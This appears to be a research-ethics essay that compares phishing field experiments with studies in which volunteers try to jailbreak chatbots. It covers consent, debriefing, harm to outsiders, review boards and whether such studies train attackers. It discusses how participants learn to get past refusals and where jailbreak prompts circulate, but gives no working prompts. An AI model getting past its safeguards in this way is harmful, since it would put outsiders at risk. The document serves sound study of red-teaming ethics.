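Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz ran another Indiana experiment on users of eBay, an online auction site. Their messages looked like phishing, but the link led to the real eBay, and the researchers learned only that somebody had logged in. About 11 per cent of users logged in. The researchers never told the users about the study.

The university's press release, *More Internet users may be taking phishing bait than thought* (2006), says that debriefing was judged the only part of the experiment that could hurt anyone. Subjects might feel embarrassed, or wrongly conclude that the researchers had taken sensitive information.

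Finn and Jakobsson defended this reasoning in a 2007 paper, which is quoted at length in *ethical phishing experiments have to lie?* (kc, 2009), a post on the blog of CAIDA, an internet research group. They argue that a phishing study should not affect anyone's welfare as long as the researchers protect any information subjects give away, and that the deception violates no absolute right because there is no recognised absolute right to know the truth. They also argue that debriefing might upset people who would otherwise never have known, and that researchers may sometimes leave it out because the regulation requires further information only when appropriate.

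The argument has some support in ordinary practice. Oregon State University allows its review board to waive debriefing that may do more harm than the deception. Its example is a student whom researchers chose for earlier "negative" behaviour, and who might be better off not knowing why. The university also warns about "inflicted insight", a term it takes from Milgram's critic Baumrind for self-knowledge that people would rather not have. A phishing debriefing can cause a mild form of this by telling participants that they gave their password to a stranger.

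But kc thinks the argument is self-defeating, because people would be upset to learn that researchers had deceived them, and the proposed remedy is to deceive them completely. If subjects' anger is a reason not to tell them, the case for secrecy is stronger for more objectionable studies, because those would make subjects angrier.

When researchers don't tell participants about a study, they also lose evidence of any harm it did. Nobody in the eBay experiment could complain about it or withdraw their data, so the lack of complaints doesn't show that it was harmless. The Indiana students could do both, and the researchers learned from their reactions about problems to avoid next time, such as the distress of people whom the emails falsely named as senders.

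Researchers can avoid much of the embarrassment by explaining the study to everyone without telling individuals how they did. *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, a field experiment at a Dutch ministry, took a similar approach. The day after the last phishing email, the researchers told all employees why and how they had run the experiment, how it protected employees' privacy, and where to send questions. They also assured employees that nothing would happen to anyone who had entered personal details. Some employees will still have realised that they had been fooled, but they found out at the same time as colleagues who had been fooled too.

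*Honesty in Human Subject Research* lists four purposes that ethicists give for debriefing: to remove false beliefs, ease distress, hold investigators accountable for the deception, and let people withdraw their data. The paper argues that none of this reverses the deception, because people can't consent to something after it has happened. A review board therefore has to decide before the study begins whether the deception is justified, without relying on the debriefing to make it right.

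### Finn's later conditions

By 2017, Finn was asking for more safeguards. He and a co-author argued that phishing experiments without informed consent can be ethical if researchers minimise risks, protect confidentiality and privacy, let people opt out beforehand, and debrief them afterwards. Each condition leaves a problem unresolved.

Researchers can minimise the risk to targets by never storing passwords, but this doesn't protect the friends whose names the researchers use. Finn and his co-author consider social phishing harder to justify because it involves both the target and the friend without their consent.

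Even if researchers store no passwords, confidentiality is hard to protect because they may still know who gave one away. The Indiana researchers knew because their records linked each login to a student's network account. In a workplace experiment, an employer might want the names of the employees who gave away their passwords.

Letting people opt out of a phishing experiment beforehand gives them some control, but a clear notice puts them on guard and a vague one doesn't inform them. Silence is also weak evidence of agreement, because people who never open the notice will end up in the study, and they may be the ones who handle email carelessly. If cautious people opt out, the measured phishing success rate will be too high.

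Debriefing can still embarrass people, as Finn had argued ten years earlier. His later paper favours samples small enough for researchers to debrief everyone in person. That would rule out the largest field experiments, including some of the most informative.

### Newer studies, with and without consent

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. More than 19,500 employees were randomly assigned to five groups and received ten different phishing messages over eight months in 2023. In four groups, anyone who clicked on a link saw one of several kinds of training. In the fifth, the control group, they saw only an error page that didn't mention phishing.

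The training reduced the average failure rate by only 2 per cent. More than half of training sessions ended within ten seconds, and more than 56 per cent of employees clicked at least one link during the trial.

Ho and colleagues call the trial a "quality-improvement effort". Employers routinely phish their own staff, and under the Common Rule this isn't research if they only want to improve their own security. But random assignment and a control group are suited to producing general knowledge, and the paper draws conclusions about training well beyond one hospital. An employee who clicks on a link is affected in the same way whether or not the trial is called research.

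The results also weaken the popular defence that phishing experiments teach their targets to be careful. Jagatic and colleagues had told their board that greater awareness was one of the benefits. If people leave a training page within seconds, many may not read a debriefing email either. Still, the finding is valuable to organisations that spend money and staff time on such training, and it would have been hard to obtain without a control group.

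Other researchers have asked for consent and still fooled people. For *We set out to craft a phishing scam* (2025), Reuters and Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher, sent nine emails written by five chatbots to 108 older people, all unpaid volunteers. About 11 per cent clicked. Giving consent may have made the volunteers more careful, which would lower the rate, but the reporters had also picked the nine most convincing emails from several dozen, which would raise it.

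The test shows that people can agree to a study and still fall for its emails, though it doesn't show how often criminals succeed. In 2009, kc asked whether cautious estimates from consenting subjects might be enough to influence policy. They are probably enough to warn the public that chatbots can write effective scams.

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, used no deception. They asked 180 working adults in the United States for details of their jobs, including a coworker's first name and a shared project. A language model used these details to write phishing emails, and the participants judged how convincing the emails were. The participants knew that the emails were simulated and written by AI, and no email went to a real inbox. They said they would click on 31.9 per cent of the emails when the model had only the name of the workplace, and 43.0 per cent when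 it had all the details.

The researchers used a survey because a field experiment would have meant sending such emails to real workplaces, putting participants, coworkers and employers at risk. They acknowledge that survey answers can't show what people would do with a real message. An IRB approved the study as minimal risk, but the researchers still treated coworkers' names as personal information about third parties and kept them out of the public data.

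Francia and colleagues concluded that the study needed no debriefing because it deceived nobody. But they also say that participants might later remember a simulated message as a real one, or cause confusion by discussing it with the coworker it mentioned. A short reminder at the end would have taken almost no effort. Debriefing is worthwhile whenever a study may leave people with a false belief, even if the researchers didn't mean to create it.

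### From unwitting target to willing attacker

Someone who takes part in a jailbreak study has almost the opposite role from someone in a field experiment on phishing.

| Feature | Phishing field experiment | Jailbreak study |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's role | Target | Attacker |
| What the participant knows | Usually nothing until the debriefing | The task, and usually the kind of harm |
| Consent | Usually waived | Given in advance |
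| What fails when an attack succeeds | The participant's judgement | The AI system's safeguards |
| Likely distress | Embarrassment, anger at the researchers | Disgust at the output, shame at having asked for it |
| What a success leaves behind | A record that someone was fooled | Harmful output and an attack that may work again |
| Who is most at risk from a leak | The participant | Outsiders, and the participant if the log has a name on it |

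The main objection to phishing experiments is that people don't get to choose whether to take part, which can violate their autonomy even if they lose nothing and never find out. Jailbreak studies largely avoid this objection because participants are volunteers who are told what they will be doing. But participants can't consent on behalf of anyone who might be hurt by what they produce. A successful jailbreak may be useful to anyone who gets hold of it, whereas a stolen password threatens one account and a careful phishing study never stores it. The main ethical concern in jailbreak studies is therefore the safety of outsiders rather than the participant's autonomy.

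If a company experimented on its ordinary users, for example by randomly varying how its chatbot refuses requests to see who keeps trying, those users would be unwitting subjects, like the students at Indiana. A university would struggle to justify waiving consent for such an experiment, because it could recruit volunteers instead.

Studies with volunteers can also involve deception. Suppose a team tells participants that a chatbot is guarding real instructions for a weapon, when the secret is actually invented and harmless. The lie may make participants take the task more seriously. It is easier to defend than a lie that hides a danger, because the task is safer than participants believe.

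But someone who succeeds may go home believing that they possess dangerous knowledge. They would need what Oregon State calls dehoaxing, which means convincing people that they were deceived. Telling them may not be enough, so the team could have an expert explain why the instructions would never work. The team should also say in the consent form that it is withholding some information until the end. Volunteers can accept or refuse on those terms, so the team doesn't need a full waiver.

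### When participants write the phishing emails

The closest precedent in phishing research for a jailbreak study is a 2018 experiment by Prashanth Rajivan and Cleotilde Gonzalez, in which participants played the attacker. They wrote phishing emails and were rewarded for ones that escaped detection and persuaded people to respond. Other participants then sorted these and harmless emails in a simulated inbox.

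A later study, SpearSim, also had participants write the messages. According to Francia and colleagues, participants who received more information about a target deceived more people than those who received very little.

Like lay attackers in a jailbreak study, these participants knew what they were doing, had no criminal purpose, and had to invent something that could cause harm outside the laboratory. Both kinds of study raise the question of whether such practice makes participants better attackers in real life.

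In Rajivan and Gonzalez's experiment, participants wrote phishing emails and other participants received them. The researchers controlled the inbox, so an email could fully succeed without reaching an outsider. Jailbreak studies can protect outsiders in the same way by using a private test system that guards a harmless secret. They lose that protection when participants attack a commercial chatbot, because an attack that works in the study may also work for anyone else with an account, and the output may itself be dangerous.

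The attacks also differ in what they exploit. A phishing email has to fool a person, and people have long known about fraudulent letters, whereas a jailbreak may reveal a previously unknown fault that a developer could fix. This makes a jailbreak study more useful to defenders, but also more dangerous if the fault becomes known before the developer fixes it.

### What carries over

Debriefing is as important for willing attackers as for unwitting targets, but it serves a different purpose. One of Oregon State's goals for debriefing is to convince people that their behavior resulted from the situation and not from their character. That might help someone like the participant in the Korean study who felt ashamed of repeatedly asking a chatbot for insults. The team should also tell participants what will happen to their attacks, how to withdraw them, and that permission to attack ends with the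 study.

Finn and Jakobsson warn that debriefing can cause harm, and in a study of attacks on AI safeguards it could do so by spreading the attacks. Participants may be curious about which attacks worked best, but telling them could give every participant a working jailbreak. The team can describe the results in general terms instead. An open forum like the Indiana blog would also be risky, because participants could use it to exchange attacks. A moderated group discussion would offer some of the same support.

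Researchers should also get the **consent of the host institution**. Jagatic and colleagues worked closely with Indiana's security and technology offices, which was essential because the experiment used the university's login system. The Norwegian hospital experiment in *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention* had clearance from the hospital, a regional ethics committee and the national centre for research data. For a jailbreak study, the closest equivalent to a host is the developer. If its staff don't know about the study, they may mistake participants for criminals and close their accounts. But a developer may refuse consent because it fears what a study of its product will find. This is less of a concern with hospitals, which are hardly ever the main subject of the phishing tests they permit.

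Phishing researchers also have a useful rule for protecting data: record that an attack succeeded, but don't keep what it obtained. The eBay experiment went furthest, because the researchers never had access to any passwords. A team studying jailbreaks could have software score each reply and then delete it, if the team only wants to know how often people succeed. A developer that wants to fix the fault will need the full exchange.

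A research team that uses a commercial model cannot promise to delete everything. Francia and colleagues note that OpenAI may keep logs for up to 30 days by default to monitor for abuse, and they do not claim that it retained nothing. Participants who attack a chatbot deserve the same candour, especially because their prompts are more likely to attract the provider's attention.

The case for waiving consent in phishing experiments does not apply to jailbreak studies. Phishing depends on surprise, but real jailbreakers know they are attacking a safeguard, so telling participants about the task removes much less of the realism. Permission may still change how participants behave, because a person at home might stop for fear of losing an account, while a participant has been told by a researcher that the attack is allowed. Researchers should account for this difference when estimating how often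 ordinary users would try a jailbreak.

The comparison with daily life is also weaker for attacks on AI safeguards. Almost everyone with an email account receives phishing messages, so one more adds little risk, but few people spend an hour trying to make a chatbot produce hate speech.

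## Harm to people outside the study

Third-party risk is the risk a study creates for people who are not participants. In an attack study, most of these people will never hear of the research. They might include someone named in a false story, other users of the same chatbot, or the victim of a scammer who read the published paper.

SACHRP's advice on harm to outsiders, which HHS publishes, cites the Tuskegee study. Beginning in 1975, the US government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis from the men in that study. The committee also counts research staff as outsiders, so in an attack study the outsiders would include the people who read the transcripts.

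### Direct harm and later misuse

Some harm comes directly from running a study or reporting its results. If a team's server leaks a chatbot's false accusation against a real person, that person's reputation may suffer at once. A paper that describes a small community in demeaning terms can stigmatise its members as soon as people read it.

Later misuse requires someone to choose to do harm with something from the study. A reader might copy an attack from the paper, or a participant might use what they learned.

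SACHRP separates such cases by "causal proximity", meaning how directly the harm follows from the research. If researchers expose a subject to an infectious agent and the subject infects a relative, the relative's illness is a direct result of the research. If the relative then has a rare toxic reaction to an unapproved use of a drug, that reaction results from the treatment and is only remotely connected to the study.

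A remote harm can still be likely and serious, so misuse shouldn't be ignored just because it is called remote. Its remoteness may, however, justify having somebody other than an IRB handle the problem.

### What the Common Rule tells boards to leave out

Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), an IRB should not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among a study's risks. The regulation's only example is an effect on public policy.

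SACHRP uses a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenage offenders to illustrate which harms a review board should consider. The findings could stigmatise the family of any teenager with a criminal record, and the board should consider that risk. They might also lead officials to put such families under surveillance or force them into boot-camp programmes, but the board should disregard that possibility because it depends on what policymakers later decide.

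Someone who reads about a jailbreak and uses it to run a scam is applying knowledge gained in the research. SACHRP considers a harm remote if it depends on a chain of events, even when people can foresee it. Misuse by a stranger seems to fit that description, because the stranger has to find the paper, choose to misuse it and reach a system that is still vulnerable.

The rule probably does put misuse by strangers outside the board's responsibility, even though such misuse need not be "long-range" and an attack could hurt somebody the day the paper appears. SACHRP does want boards to consider the direct effects of publishing results, but the effects it lists are lost privacy, stigma and legal risk, which can occur without any reader deciding to do harm. A scam happens only if a reader decides to commit it.

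There is a better case for letting the board consider what participants do later. The same paragraph of the regulation has boards weigh risks against the importance of the knowledge they expect a study to produce, and "knowledge" there clearly means scientific results. The skill a participant gains by spending an hour learning to get past refusals is instead an effect of taking part, like the after-effects of a drug, and the participant would keep it even if the data were useless and never published.

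SACHRP's advice includes a close parallel in which a subject's choices can harm outsiders. People in HIV prevention trials sometimes overestimate how well the treatment protects them and take more sexual risks, which endangers their partners. The committee says a review board may consider this danger and decide whether the consent process and counselling deal with it well enough.

The parallel is imperfect because the HIV subjects act on a false belief about the treatment, whereas most people who attack a chatbot after a study will know what they are doing. The comparison works best if the study leaves participants with a false belief of their own, such as that AI companies generally welcome such attacks, and less well if a participant simply wants to hurt someone.

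Even so, the exclusion is about applying findings, and reading it to cover everything a participant might do with a new skill would stretch the wording. The approval criteria also mention only risks to subjects. A board can therefore consider the risk that a participant will be prosecuted, but to consider the harm to a victim it has to rely on SACHRP's advice, which isn't binding. The size of these risks depends on what participants learn.

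The Common Rule does mention outsiders in its reporting requirements. Institutions need procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems that involve risks to subjects "or others". If a participant used an attack from the study on a real victim, the team might have to report it to the board, even though the approval criteria did not require anyone to consider that victim.

### Should boards judge consequences?

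The exclusion protects academic freedom. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) noted in a 2012 report that the federal government funds most research on human subjects only if an IRB approves it. A board that could weigh the consequences of a study's findings could therefore stop the study because its members disliked the likely conclusions. For example, a study showing that a popular chatbot fails to protect teenagers might lead to strict new laws. Board members' opinions of those laws are not a good reason to allow or forbid the study.

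Boards may also lack the knowledge to judge how an attack could spread. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), a guide to ethics in computing research, warned that boards with little technical expertise might wrongly exempt risky studies or give them only an expedited review.

*Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) describes a study in which researchers submitted deliberately flawed code to open-source software projects to test whether the projects were vulnerable to such attacks. Neither the researchers nor their IRB recognised that the study was an experiment on people. Open-source developers and other researchers condemned the study, and the team withdrew its paper.

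The main argument against the exclusion is that it may leave nobody to examine these consequences. SACHRP advises IRBs to rely on specialist committees where they exist, such as those that review radiation and dangerous biological agents, but universities don't usually have one for jailbreak research. For research outside IRB review, SACHRP says that sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors share responsibility for preventing harm to groups and communities, but each can easily assume that another has taken care of it.

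Academic freedom is a strong reason to deny an IRB a veto over unwelcome conclusions, but a much weaker reason to stop anyone from asking whether a team has warned the developer or secured its data. A board can also partly make up for its lack of expertise by consulting experts. The exclusion is a reasonable limit on IRBs, provided that someone else does the review.

### The Menlo Report's wider duty

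*The Menlo Report*, which the US Department of Homeland Security funded, applies the three Belmont principles to computing and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest. It also recommends that researchers decide whether a study needs ethical scrutiny by asking whether it has "human-harming potential", rather than whether it has human subjects. A study that attacks a chatbot could have that potential even if software wrote every prompt.

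Researchers following the report begin by listing everyone the work could affect. In a jailbreak study, the list would include the developer, other users and any group that the output demeans. It would also include malicious actors, because researchers need to work out what criminals could gain from the results and how to prevent that. The report advises them to consider whether this harm might outweigh the benefits. The Common Rule, by contrast, tells an IRB not to consider such consequences.

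The report also advises researchers to plan for accidents, for instance by listing people to contact if their safeguards fail. This advice suits attack studies well, because a team that finds a dangerous output should already have the developer's security address.

But the report is only guidance. It can help researchers think more carefully about outsiders, though they can ignore it unless a funder or publisher requires them to follow it.

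### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford University requires researchers on some projects to consider harm to people outside the study. Its Ethics and Society Review (ESR), set up in 2020, examines risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world. Researchers who win a grant from the university's main AI institute don't receive the money until they have completed the review (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021, *ESR*).

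Applicants write a statement describing their project's risks and what they will do about them. At least two academics from different fields read it and rate their concern from 1 to 5. They can ask for changes, and the discussion continues until the panel is satisfied or, in rare cases, recommends against funding. The grant programme makes the final decision.

In early statements, researchers often named a danger and then argued that it was unlikely. The organisers responded by requiring specific measures to reduce each risk. If a jailbreak team similarly argues that criminals already know plenty of attacks, it may be right, but it still hasn't explained how it will keep its own study from adding to the problem.

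The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked for a further response from all six large projects and from 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. Lead researchers on 23 of the small projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the process again, and 58 per cent said it had influenced the design of their research.

These results are encouraging but uncertain. *Ethics and society review*, the published version of the evaluation, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 77 per cent for the 58 per cent figure. The survey had no baseline, and a few researchers had chosen to apply for this grant because of the review. Respondents also reported whether they had changed their plans, which is easier to measure than whether the changes prevented harm.

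The panel has treated misuse differently from case to case. One team wanted to build models for analysing satellite and similar images. It acknowledged that authoritarian governments might use them for surveillance, but argued that such governments already had the resources to build their own. The panel replied that naming the danger did little to prevent misuse and suggested further measures, but let the project proceed without asking for a response.

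Researchers on a later project planned an algorithm to predict the toxicity of new chemicals and realised that someone could use it to design poisons. They proposed explaining the tool's intended uses and monitoring how people used it. Stanford HAI (2024), which awards the grants, reports in a letter to the National Science Foundation that panelists encouraged them to do more. The researchers consulted policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists and found the existing guidance inadequate. They then returned to the panel, which began developing a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

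By November 2024, the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, and deliberate misuse had come up as a risk in 61 per cent of the institute's projects. A panel with that much experience would probably be better prepared than an ordinary IRB to assess a jailbreak study.

The weakness of tying review to funding is that attack studies can be very cheap. The gift cards for all 92 participants in the fake news experiment by Yu and colleagues cost $1,380. A team that can find that much money elsewhere does not need the grant, so it does not need to complete the review.

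### Review at the conference

Most researchers want to publish, so conferences can influence studies that neither an IRB nor a grant panel has seen, including those run by companies. According to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), NeurIPS, a large AI conference, introduced new ethics guidelines in 2021, accepted several papers on condition that their authors dealt with ethical concerns, and rejected one on ethical grounds. ICLR, another large AI conference, screened 190 papers with ethics flags in 2023.

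Security conferences have gone further, but the rules change from year to year. For its 2026 Security Symposium, USENIX, a computing association, required every submission to include an ethics appendix of up to one page. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) explains that the appendix had to analyse the effects on stakeholders, much as *The Menlo Report* recommends. Authors also had to attest that they had considered the ethics of the research and that their plans after publication were ethical. The chairs could reject a paper without review if its ethics statements were missing or inadequate.

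For 2027, USENIX no longer requires the appendix but strongly encourages it. Reviewers still evaluate the ethics of the research and its implications, and the conference can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX expects established research methods to need only limited analysis, so authors and reviewers can concentrate on work that poses a new or substantial risk of harm.

This change may save effort on routine papers, but authors now have to decide for themselves whether their study is routine. A jailbreak team could easily regard its method as established, because security researchers have attacked systems for decades. Recruiting untrained people to do the attacking is much newer, so the team would be wise to write the appendix anyway.

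The bigger problem is that reviewers read a paper after the participants have left with whatever they learned and any leak has already happened. Reviewers can still influence how the authors publish their attacks, but a rejected paper may appear at another conference or online. Conference review is most useful for influencing what authors do next and how other researchers plan their studies once they learn what reviewers will accept.

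### When consequences and rights point in different directions

Even well-informed reviewers can disagree because they reason differently. Consequentialists judge an action by its results, and utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, add up its effects on everyone's wellbeing. People who reason from rights, a form of deontological ethics, consider what people owe one another and may rule out an action whatever its benefits. Kohno and colleagues constructed simplified cases in which the two approaches lead to opposite answers.

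In one case, criminals steal the records of a company that uses AI to match job applicants with employers, and post them online. Many applicants ask everyone to delete the data, and all the public copies disappear. A research group still has a copy and wants to use it to test whether the AI is biased by race or gender. The researchers would publish nothing that identified an applicant, but they would have to keep the data in case the company challenged their results.

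A utilitarian would let the researchers use the applicants' stolen records, because the theft has already harmed the applicants and many more people could benefit if the research leads to fairer hiring. On the rights-based view that the paper takes from Immanuel Kant, the researchers must not use the data. The applicants have a right to privacy and have asked for their data to be deleted, so using it would treat them merely as a means to help others. Contacting them for permission wouldn't solve the problem, because the researchers would have to use the stolen records to find them.

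Whether utilitarians or defenders of rights favour openness depends on the case. In another case, researchers discover a flaw in a medical implant whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Nobody can repair the flaw, and by assumption nobody will ever exploit it. A utilitarian would keep it secret, because frightened patients might give up a device that adds ten years to their lives. On the rights-based view, the researchers must disclose the flaw because patients are entitled to make an informed choice.

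The same reasoning can apply to a hypothetical jailbreak study in which a university tests whether ordinary people can get a chatbot to write believable false accusations against real public figures. Participants would use the names of 20 local councillors without the councillors' knowledge. Suppose that invented names wouldn't answer the question, that the developer would use the results to protect thousands of people, and that the chance of an accusation leaking is very small.

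A utilitarian would probably approve, because a large benefit to thousands outweighs a small risk to 20 people. A defender of rights would object even if nothing leaked, because the team would be using the councillors' names and reputations for its own purposes without their consent.

If all 20 councillors agree, the rights-based objection largely disappears. But a participant might still use the same approach later to smear a former partner, and a utilitarian has to count that harm no matter who causes it. If the developer is slow to fix the fault and several participants misuse what they learned, the total harm could exceed the benefit, and the utilitarian would then reject the study.

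A defender of rights might now be the more permissive of the two, because the researchers aren't using the former partner as a means to anything and the participant is responsible for freely choosing to do harm. But Kohno and colleagues point out that if disclosing the implant's flaw led to more attacks on patients, a rights-based analysis would have to consider those patients' rights too. Researchers who can foresee that they are helping someone commit a wrong may likewise share some responsibility for it.

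For real decisions, Kohno and colleagues recommend using both approaches. In a process they call "ethics modeling", researchers list the people a decision could affect and what each of them could lose. They then work out the benefits, harms and rights involved, first assuming that no attacker appears and then assuming that one does. In the study of false accusations, the analysis without an attacker would highlight the councillors' missing consent, and the analysis with one would highlight the former partner and how quickly the developer can fix the fault.

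Researchers should consider harm to people outside the study before choosing a design, because anyone who has already decided can usually find a theory to justify the decision. The team can still look for volunteers willing to let the study use their names, and agree with the developer on a timetable for repairs. If it can do neither, it may have to abandon the study.

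## Whether a study trains new attackers

A person who spends an hour getting past a chatbot's refusals may become better at it. If they later use that skill to hurt someone, the researchers will have helped train them. Review boards have little clear authority to weigh this danger, so researchers mostly have to judge it themselves.

Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to do something, here something harmful, over what they could do without the study or tool. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express the uplift from an AI system as a ratio:

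*U* = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

The people working without AI keep search engines and other ordinary resources, so the ratio measures only what the AI adds. A ratio of 1 means the AI adds nothing, and a ratio of 5 means people do five times as well with it. If people can do the task only with AI, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues think that result should get the closest scrutiny.

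A research team could calculate a similar ratio for a jailbreak study by comparing participants with comparable people who didn't take part. The ratio would measure only skill at getting past safeguards. The ability to do harm also depends on how useful the AI's answers are, so learning to extract useless answers doesn't make someone more dangerous.

### Five premises

The worry that a study trains attackers depends on five premises:

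1. Participants gain skill at getting past safeguards.
2. They keep that skill after the study.
3. It works on the AI systems in use when they want to misuse it.
4. They could not easily have learned it elsewhere.
5. Some of them would use it to do harm.

A study adds an attacker only if all five conditions are true of the same person. If one participant becomes skilled but doesn't want to hurt anyone, and another is malicious but learns nothing, the study has not added an attacker.

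### Gaining skill and keeping it

The best evidence that participants learn comes from the Korean study of stereotypes about universities. Kim and colleagues report that most participants got stuck at first, but their attacks became much more sophisticated and successful once they got one harmful answer. One participant said, "I got the hang of it as I went along."

The researchers gave these participants some coaching in the form of optional templates, which most kept open in a separate browser window. Participants said the templates helped them build an intuition for the task, but that examples closer to their subject, such as other participants' successful prompts, would have helped more. One person ignored the templates and looked up jailbreaking in the academic literature instead.

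The improvement is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it formally, and each person made only a few attacks. Some people reused an approach that had worked, with small changes, so they may have learned one trick rather than a general skill. Some of the novices in Yu and colleagues' experiment never succeeded. Many participants, but not all, probably improve during a session.

Neither team brought participants back months later to try again, so it is unknown whether they keep the skill. They may forget much of what they learned in 45 minutes, but anyone who saves a working prompt doesn't have to remember it.

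A saved prompt may not work for long. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), which draws on interviews with 28 people who attacked language models, describes prompts as "fragile" because developers keep changing their models to block attacks. The paper also mentions research on attacks that work against many models. A general understanding of how models fail probably stays useful longer than any one prompt.

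The subject of the attack also matters. A participant who gets a chatbot to insult graduates of a provincial university has not shown that they could get weapons information from it, because the developer may guard the two subjects very differently.

### What a successful jailbreak is worth

Two biology trials published in February 2026, neither of them a study of jailbreaking, help show how much a novice could gain from an AI system that doesn't refuse.

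The first, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), gave biology novices difficult problems to solve on a computer. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy worked on written problems over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the ordinary internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, each did coding tasks either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. People using AI could consult several of the leading models of mid-2025 and compare their answers.

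The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure appears to be an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5 per cent without AI and just over 17 per cent with it, an increase of roughly three and a half times. On a test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 27.7 per cent, novices without it 5.1 per cent, and experts without it 22.2 per cent, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. AI gave no clear advantage on one long virology task for which everyone received the key research paper, which suggests that much of its benefit on other tasks came from finding the right information.

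Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that 89.6 per cent of participants "reported little difficulty" getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. In the body of the paper, they say only that 89.6 per cent gave no indication of difficulty. The researchers used software, including language models, to analyse what participants had written, so a person who never mentioned safeguards could count towards the figure. Some participants also had experience of testing language models. The result therefore can't show that nine in ten ordinary people can jailbreak a chatbot.

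It does suggest that safeguards rarely hindered these participants. If so, a lesson in jailbreaking would have helped them little with this kind of question. Such lessons become more useful as safeguards improve and fewer people can defeat them unaided. Researchers who attack a well-protected system therefore have more reason to worry about what they teach than researchers who attack a weak one.

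Someone who has correct answers on a screen is also still far from being able to make a working virus. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes lack of skill in carrying out complex procedures as one of the main barriers that keep novices from making biological weapons.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that barrier in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a stand-in for a dangerous virus. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, and the researchers then randomly assigned half to work with AI and the internet and half with the internet alone. Neither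 group received scientific guidance.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, so Hong and colleagues also pooled results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

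The models in this trial ran without their safety classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests and replies. Participants therefore had much of what a successful jailbreak would have given them, although the models may still have refused some requests. So a jailbreak in mid-2025 would probably have given a novice only modest help with this work. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold uplift as an example of an effect large enough to cause concern, and the trial's upper estimate is well below that.

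Models have improved greatly since then, so that estimate is not a reliable guide to the systems of late 2026. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who had run such trials. One complained that people don't distinguish how well users do with AI today from how well they might do after a few more years of practice. Another, who worked on cybersecurity, doubted that the test environment was realistic enough.

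*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects instead that help for experts matters more than help for novices and comes earlier. This is a good reason not to treat the trial as reassurance about AI in general, but it matters less for studies of lay participants, few of whom are trained virologists.

The laboratory result is also a poor guide to harms done mainly with words. A person who gets a chatbot to write a false accusation or a fraudulent email can send it immediately, without any laboratory work. Jailbreaking skill may therefore make more difference to ordinary fraud and harassment than to biological weapons.

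### Learning it elsewhere

People who want to jailbreak a chatbot can learn how online, without a university's help. Yu and colleagues drew their catalogue of jailbreaks from online forums. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed shared theirs on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack, and one also mentioned TikTok. Even professionals had relied on Twitter to build their collections of attacks, according to the same paper.

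This supply makes the fourth premise doubtful for anyone determined to do harm. Such a person would probably have searched for a jailbreak anyway, so the study saves them a little time. The study makes the most difference to someone who would never have thought of looking. That person may have no plan to hurt anyone when the study ends, but could remember what they learned six months later, during an angry divorce. Misuse that a study causes is therefore likely to be impulsive and small in scale, although it could be devastating for the victim.

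### Who would misuse it

Inie and colleagues' interviews offer some insight into why people attack language models. The sample included researchers and professional testers, some from Microsoft or Google, although the study is often cited as interviews with hobbyists. One interviewee did inventory at a cannabis farm. Most attacked models in their own time, mainly out of curiosity or for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Many also worried about the harm that models might do if nobody exposed their faults.

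By their own account, none of the 28 interviewees wanted to hurt anyone or break the law. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people would be unlikely to admit such motives. They also began by approaching the people who posted most openly about their attacks, and they treat the absence of malice as part of the definition of red teaming, so someone who quietly used a jailbreak for fraud would be very unlikely to appear in the sample. The interviews show that people can attack models enthusiastically without malice, but not how many of a study's participants would later do harm.

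*To hack or not to hack, that is the ethical question* (Manne, 2026) reports a University at Buffalo survey of more than 500 undergraduates, in which students who were interested in legal, authorised hacking also tended to be interested in illegal hacking. Lawrence Sanders, one of the researchers, warns of "ethical fading", in which authorised practice makes hacking routine and gradually blurs the line between legitimate and illegitimate use.

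If ethical fading happens in jailbreak studies, taking part could improve people's skills and make them more willing to misuse them. But the survey measured students' interest only once. It didn't follow them through any training or record whether they had hacked anything, and interest doesn't always lead to action.

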